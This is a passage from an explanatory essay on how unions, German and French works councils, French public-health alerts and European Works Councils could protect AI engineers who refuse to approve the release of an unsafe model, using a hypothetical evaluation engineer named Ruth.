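Google could also move a disputed project. If 300 people in London declined to work on a military system, managers might give it to a team in California, where no union could object. The right would still protect the 300, and Google would lose time and expertise. Their refusal would stop the project only if they knew something that nobody else at the company did.

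Automation could reduce even that leverage. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn they should organise now, before companies can say AI has made researchers replaceable. A company that uses AI agents for most of its engineering could keep running during a strike with those agents and a few managers. It could also avoid refusals by letting software approve releases. A union that wants a conscience clause should therefore also bargain for a rule that certain decisions need a human signature. In Britain the company could decline to discuss that rule, so the union would need to raise it while its members are still hard to replace.

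For now, the campaign has probably achieved more through publicity than it could through the compulsory bargaining procedure. After Liguori publicly criticised DeepMind's non-disparagement clause, the company began looking at amending existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. Staff achieved this without union recognition. A conscience clause is a bigger concession because it would burden Google every time someone used it. A narrow win on a low turnout is unlikely to secure one, though a large majority might.

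Ruth cannot form a union by six o'clock, but she could ask the other evaluation engineers to sign a joint message objecting that managers are pressing them to approve results they believe are unsafe. The message should present this pressure as a problem with their working conditions, because section 7 might then protect everyone who signs. If she already had a union contract, the company would need a good reason to dismiss her and would have to defend it before an arbitrator, who could order the company to reinstate her with back pay. But arbitrators usually expect employees to obey an order first and complain afterwards, unless the order is illegal or puts them in danger. By the time an arbitrator heard Ruth's complaint, the model would have been on sale for months, so her contract would also need a clause letting her leave the form blank until the dispute was settled.

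## What European works councils can block

A conscience clause at DeepMind would depend on what a union could persuade Google to accept. Employees in Germany and France can also elect a works council, whose core rights are set by statute. Some councils have used these rights to delay projects involving AI that the company's own staff would use. Councils have much less power over AI that a company sells to the public, such as the model Ruth tested.

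### The German veto over monitoring

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (Federal Ministry of Justice, 2001) lets employees elect a council in any establishment that normally has at least five permanent employees. An office of 300 people would have a council of nine. The act also covers the German offices of foreign companies. But L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, explains that a unit needs some autonomy and local managers who can give instructions, so a few researchers who take all their instructions from San Francisco might not qualify.

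The council's strongest power is co-determination, which means the employer may not go ahead until the council agrees. It applies to a fixed list of subjects, including "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court applies the rule to any technology capable of monitoring staff, whether or not it was designed for that purpose. Most workplace software has this capability because it keeps some record of who did what. Even the employers' association Südwesttextil accepts, in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), that introducing AI systems regularly requires the council's agreement.

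If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair votes only to break a tie. The decision binds both sides, so the council loses its veto if the chair sides with the employer. An employer with a reasonable case may well get its software, perhaps with limits on how managers use the records.

Even if a plan to use AI in working procedures involves no monitoring, the employer must tell the council about it, hand over the necessary documents and discuss the effects on staff early enough for objections to influence the plan. These duties do not give the council a veto, but it can bring in an outside expert to help it understand the plan. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert. The act waives this requirement when the council has to assess AI, though the council and the employer must still agree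 on the details.

dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September that German employers wanted to limit and speed up works councils' involvement in certain cases, so that companies could restructure more freely. In December the national federations of employers and unions agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

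### The ChatGPT decision in Hamburg

The first German court decision on ChatGPT at work went against the works council. A company wanted its staff to try generative AI and published guidelines for its use on the intranet. Employees would open ChatGPT in a browser, through their private accounts. The works council for the corporate group objected that the company needed the council's agreement, according to Schulke and Papke's *Germany*.

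On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled for the company. The council had relied partly on its right of co-determination over employees' conduct. The court held that this right covers how employees behave towards each other and the company, whereas the guidelines governed how they did their work. It also rejected the argument about monitoring because, although OpenAI might have recorded what employees typed, their employer could not see those records.

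The Hamburg ruling is narrow. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses that the company provided no AI system of its own and that nobody had to use ChatGPT. If the company had bought accounts for its staff and been able to read their prompts, the works council would probably have won its argument about monitoring.

The Hamburg court's point about work instructions matters more for an engineer like Ruth. When her manager tells her to approve a release, he is telling her how to do her job, so by the court's reasoning a works council could not veto the instruction, however dangerous the model was.

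### Using a model and selling it

Suppose an AI company gave its new model to 300 employees in Munich as a coding assistant that logged their work. The works council could hold up the assistant until it had agreed rules for the logs with the company. Meanwhile, the company could sell the model to a million customers without the council's agreement.

The council would still get some information about the sale through the company's finance committee. A German company with more than 100 permanent employees must have one, and the council appoints its members. The committee meets monthly, and the employer must inform it about production, marketing and investment, unless this would put trade secrets at risk. The committee could therefore learn that a release was coming and ask whether the model had passed its tests, though the company might refuse to show it the results.

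The council's other duties under the act are also limited. It must check that the employer obeys the law, but only laws "for the benefit of the employees", and the EU AI Act's rules on dangerous models mainly protect other people. Its environmental protection duties concern the establishment itself, such as its buildings and working methods. The act also expressly forbids the council to interfere in management by acting on its own.

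These limits are reasonable because the 300 people in Munich elected the council to represent their own interests, not those of hospital patients. Its voters may also want the release, since many of them could hold shares and worry about losing to a rival. A council with a veto over products might use it to save jobs more often than to stop a dangerous model. Staff do know things about the model that no outsider does, which is a reason to involve councils, but it supports a right to be heard better than it supports a veto.

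A works council could do more to protect engineers who refuse unsafe work than to block a release. It can sign a voluntary works agreement on subjects outside the compulsory list, probably including a conscience clause. Such agreements bind the employer directly, so an engineer could enforce the clause herself and could not sign it away without the council's consent. British unions have trouble securing this kind of protection.

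The conciliation committee cannot impose a conscience clause on an unwilling employer. An employer that agrees to one can end the agreement with three months' notice, unless the agreement provides otherwise, and a voluntary clause then lapses. The engineers would have three months' warning, which is more than Google's staff had when the company deleted its weapons pledge.

### The French right to be consulted

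In France, the equivalent body is the social and economic committee. Companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult it before they introduce new technology. The employer may ignore the committee's opinion, but French courts have been willing to stop companies that went ahead without asking for it.

The best-known case began in January 2024, when a company told its committee that it planned to deploy several AI applications. After several unsuccessful requests for a formal consultation, the committee went to the court in Nanterre, outside Paris. Management then opened a consultation, but had already begun a pilot. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the dispute was over whether a company must consult about the pilot itself or only when it decides whether to keep the tools.

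On 14 February 2025 the court held that the pilot had required prior consultation. It suspended the project until consultation was complete and fined the company, as Ogletree Deakins reported. The order makes it harder for a company to call a rollout a test and delay consultation until people depend on it. Mondaq suggested, however, that very limited experiments might still be exempt.

A French court in Créteil went further that July, suspending two press companies' use of generative AI until the consultation had ended. The companies belong to the Infopro Digital group, whose titles include *L'Usine Nouvelle*. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* quotes the judge's reasoning that AI is plainly a new technology and could affect journalists' working conditions.

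Works councils do not always win in court. In February 2026 a Paris court found that a company could introduce Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, without consulting its works council, because the project was not important enough (see *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, by the law firm CMS). *Déploiement de l'IA*, CMS's review of the later cases, puts more weight on a tool's effects than on the technology, and criticises some of the judges' reasoning. All these decisions are urgent orders from courts of first instance, so a higher court could still change the rule.

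Mondaq estimates that a proper consultation can delay a rollout by one month, or two if the committee brings in an expert. That would be a serious delay for a company trying to beat a rival by a few days. But the cases all concerned tools for employees. French committees also have a right to be consulted on the general running of the company, which might cover a change of strategy that affected jobs. It would be hard to argue that this right covers the release of another model.

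### An alert about dangerous products

French law also requires a worker to alert her employer immediately if she believes in good faith that the establishment's products or manufacturing processes seriously endanger public health or the environment. The rule, in French Business Law's *Article L4133-1*, requires a written record of the alert. The employer must then tell her what it intends to do.

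A member of the social and economic committee who learns of such a danger, for example from a worker, must also raise the alert. Under French Business Law's *Article L4133-2*, the employer must then examine the situation with that member. Because an elected staff representative is now involved, a manager cannot simply tell the worker to drop her concern.

If the employer does nothing for a month, the worker or the committee member can take the alert to the prefect, the state's local representative. The committee learns of every alert and its outcome, according to OPPBTP's *Article L4133-4 du Code du travail* (2022). The union federation Solidaires says that an employer may not punish a worker for raising an alert, and that the committee must meet after a serious event at the establishment that harmed, or could have harmed, public health or the environment.

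No French court seems to have decided whether the rule covers AI models. The words "manufacturing processes" suggest factories and chemicals, but "products" is broad, and nothing in the article limits it to physical goods. The EU's revised product liability directive expressly treats software as a product. That is a different law, but a worker's lawyer could use it to argue that the ordinary meaning of "product" has changed to include software.

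The article covers products that the establishment uses as well as those it makes, so a Paris office that tests the model should fall within it, even if the company objects that the office does not make the model.

"Public health" is a harder condition to meet. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus would threaten public health in the ordinary sense. Ruth's model threatens hospitals' computers, and patients would suffer only if a criminal used it and the attack interrupted their care, so a court might treat the matter as computer crime. But most people would consider an attack that closed several emergency departments a public health problem, and the article does not require the product to cause the harm by itself. Ruth would have a reasonable argument, though a model that mainly helped fraudsters would probably fall outside the rule.

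If a court accepted the argument, the French alert would cover more dangers than California's SB 53, because the alert requires no minimum number of victims and does not exclude attacks that a human directs.

The article's weakness is that it requires the employer to answer the alert but not to delay the product. A prefect has powers over polluting factories but no obvious power over the release of an AI model. If Ruth raised the alert on Thursday afternoon and the company did not respond, she would have to wait a month before going to the prefect, and by then customers would have had the model for about four weeks.

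### European Works Councils

Managers in another country may decide to release a model, and a local works council cannot reach them. European Works Councils, which the EU introduced in 1994 and now regulates through a 2009 directive, bring employees' representatives from several countries together with a company's central management. A company is large enough for one if it has at least 1,000 employees across the participating countries, including at least 150 in each of two countries. An AI company with 400 people in Europe would be too small, although its Munich office could still have a German works council.

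In a company large enough for a European works council, management has to open negotiations only if at least 100 employees in at least two countries, or their representatives, ask for one. If management does not hold the first meeting within six months of the request, a standard set of rules applies.

*Directive (EU) 2025/2450*, which revised the rules on European works councils, clarified that a matter is transnational, and so within a council's remit, if management's plans can reasonably be expected to affect workers in more than one member state. A plan aimed at one country also counts if it would affect workers in another. The effects must be substantial, and ordinary operational decisions do not count.

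The definition of a transnational matter leaves out most product releases because it concerns effects on the company's workers. A model could endanger hospitals in every EU country and still fall outside it. If the company planned to replace its support staff in Dublin and Warsaw with the same model, the council would have a right to be consulted about the job losses.

Where the council must be consulted, it can give its opinion before management decides. The revised directive entitles it to a written response with reasons before the decision becomes final. Management can then proceed as planned. It can also require the council to keep information secret, or withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the company, but must explain why.

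The revision mainly improves enforcement. Member states must set financial penalties for companies that fail to inform or consult, and must take the company's turnover into account or make the penalties similarly dissuasive. Linking fines to turnover could matter to a company the size of Google, for which a fixed fine might be trivial. But most of the new rules will not apply until 2 January 2029.

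Google is one AI developer with such a council. UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, announced the company's first European Works Council agreement during a round of layoffs. The agreement covers staff in Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU. If it includes the company that employs DeepMind's researchers, they may already have a way to question central management while they wait for a union ballot. Under the directive's standard rules, a council receives information about production and sales, so it could ask about military customers but could not make Google drop one.

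### Ruth in Munich and Paris

If Ruth worked in Munich, the council could not stop Friday's release, but it could make her much harder to dismiss. She could complain to the company that her manager was treating her unfairly by pressing her to sign, and ask a council member to help. The company would not be allowed to punish her for complaining. If the council thinks her complaint is justified and management disagrees, the council can usually take the dispute to the conciliation committee, but it could not do so by six o'clock.

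The company would have to consult the council and give its reasons before dismissing Ruth, or the dismissal would be void. The council would have a week to object to a dismissal with notice, for example because the company could give her another job. If the council objected and Ruth sued, the company would normally have to keep employing her on the same terms until the case ended, if she asked it to. Her shares would probably keep vesting, whereas in San Francisco they would stop as soon as she lost her job.

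The company has two ways around this. It could call Ruth's refusal serious misconduct and dismiss her without notice. The council would then have three days to object, and she would lose her right to stay at work during the lawsuit. The company could also argue that she is an executive, because the act does not generally protect staff who regularly have substantial influence over important business decisions. An engineer who must sign off on every release might come close to that description, and a very high salary can count against her in doubtful cases. Ruth would probably qualify as an ordinary employee if she only reports whether a model has passed its tests.

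This assumes that the Munich office has a council. If it does not, three employees can call a meeting to start an election. The law protects employees who set up a council from dismissal, but IG Metall (2025), the union for much of German industry, warns staff at technology companies that employers "don't always play fair". Ruth should start a council before she has to deal with a failed test.

In Paris, Ruth should send her employer a written public health alert on Thursday and ask a committee member to raise one too. She should describe what an attack could do to patients, because "eleven break-ins" sounds like a computer problem. The company would have to answer both alerts, and she would have a dated record if it later punished her. In either city, she could also report a breach of the AI Act to the authorities under the EU Whistleblower Directive, but the model could still go on sale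 on Friday.
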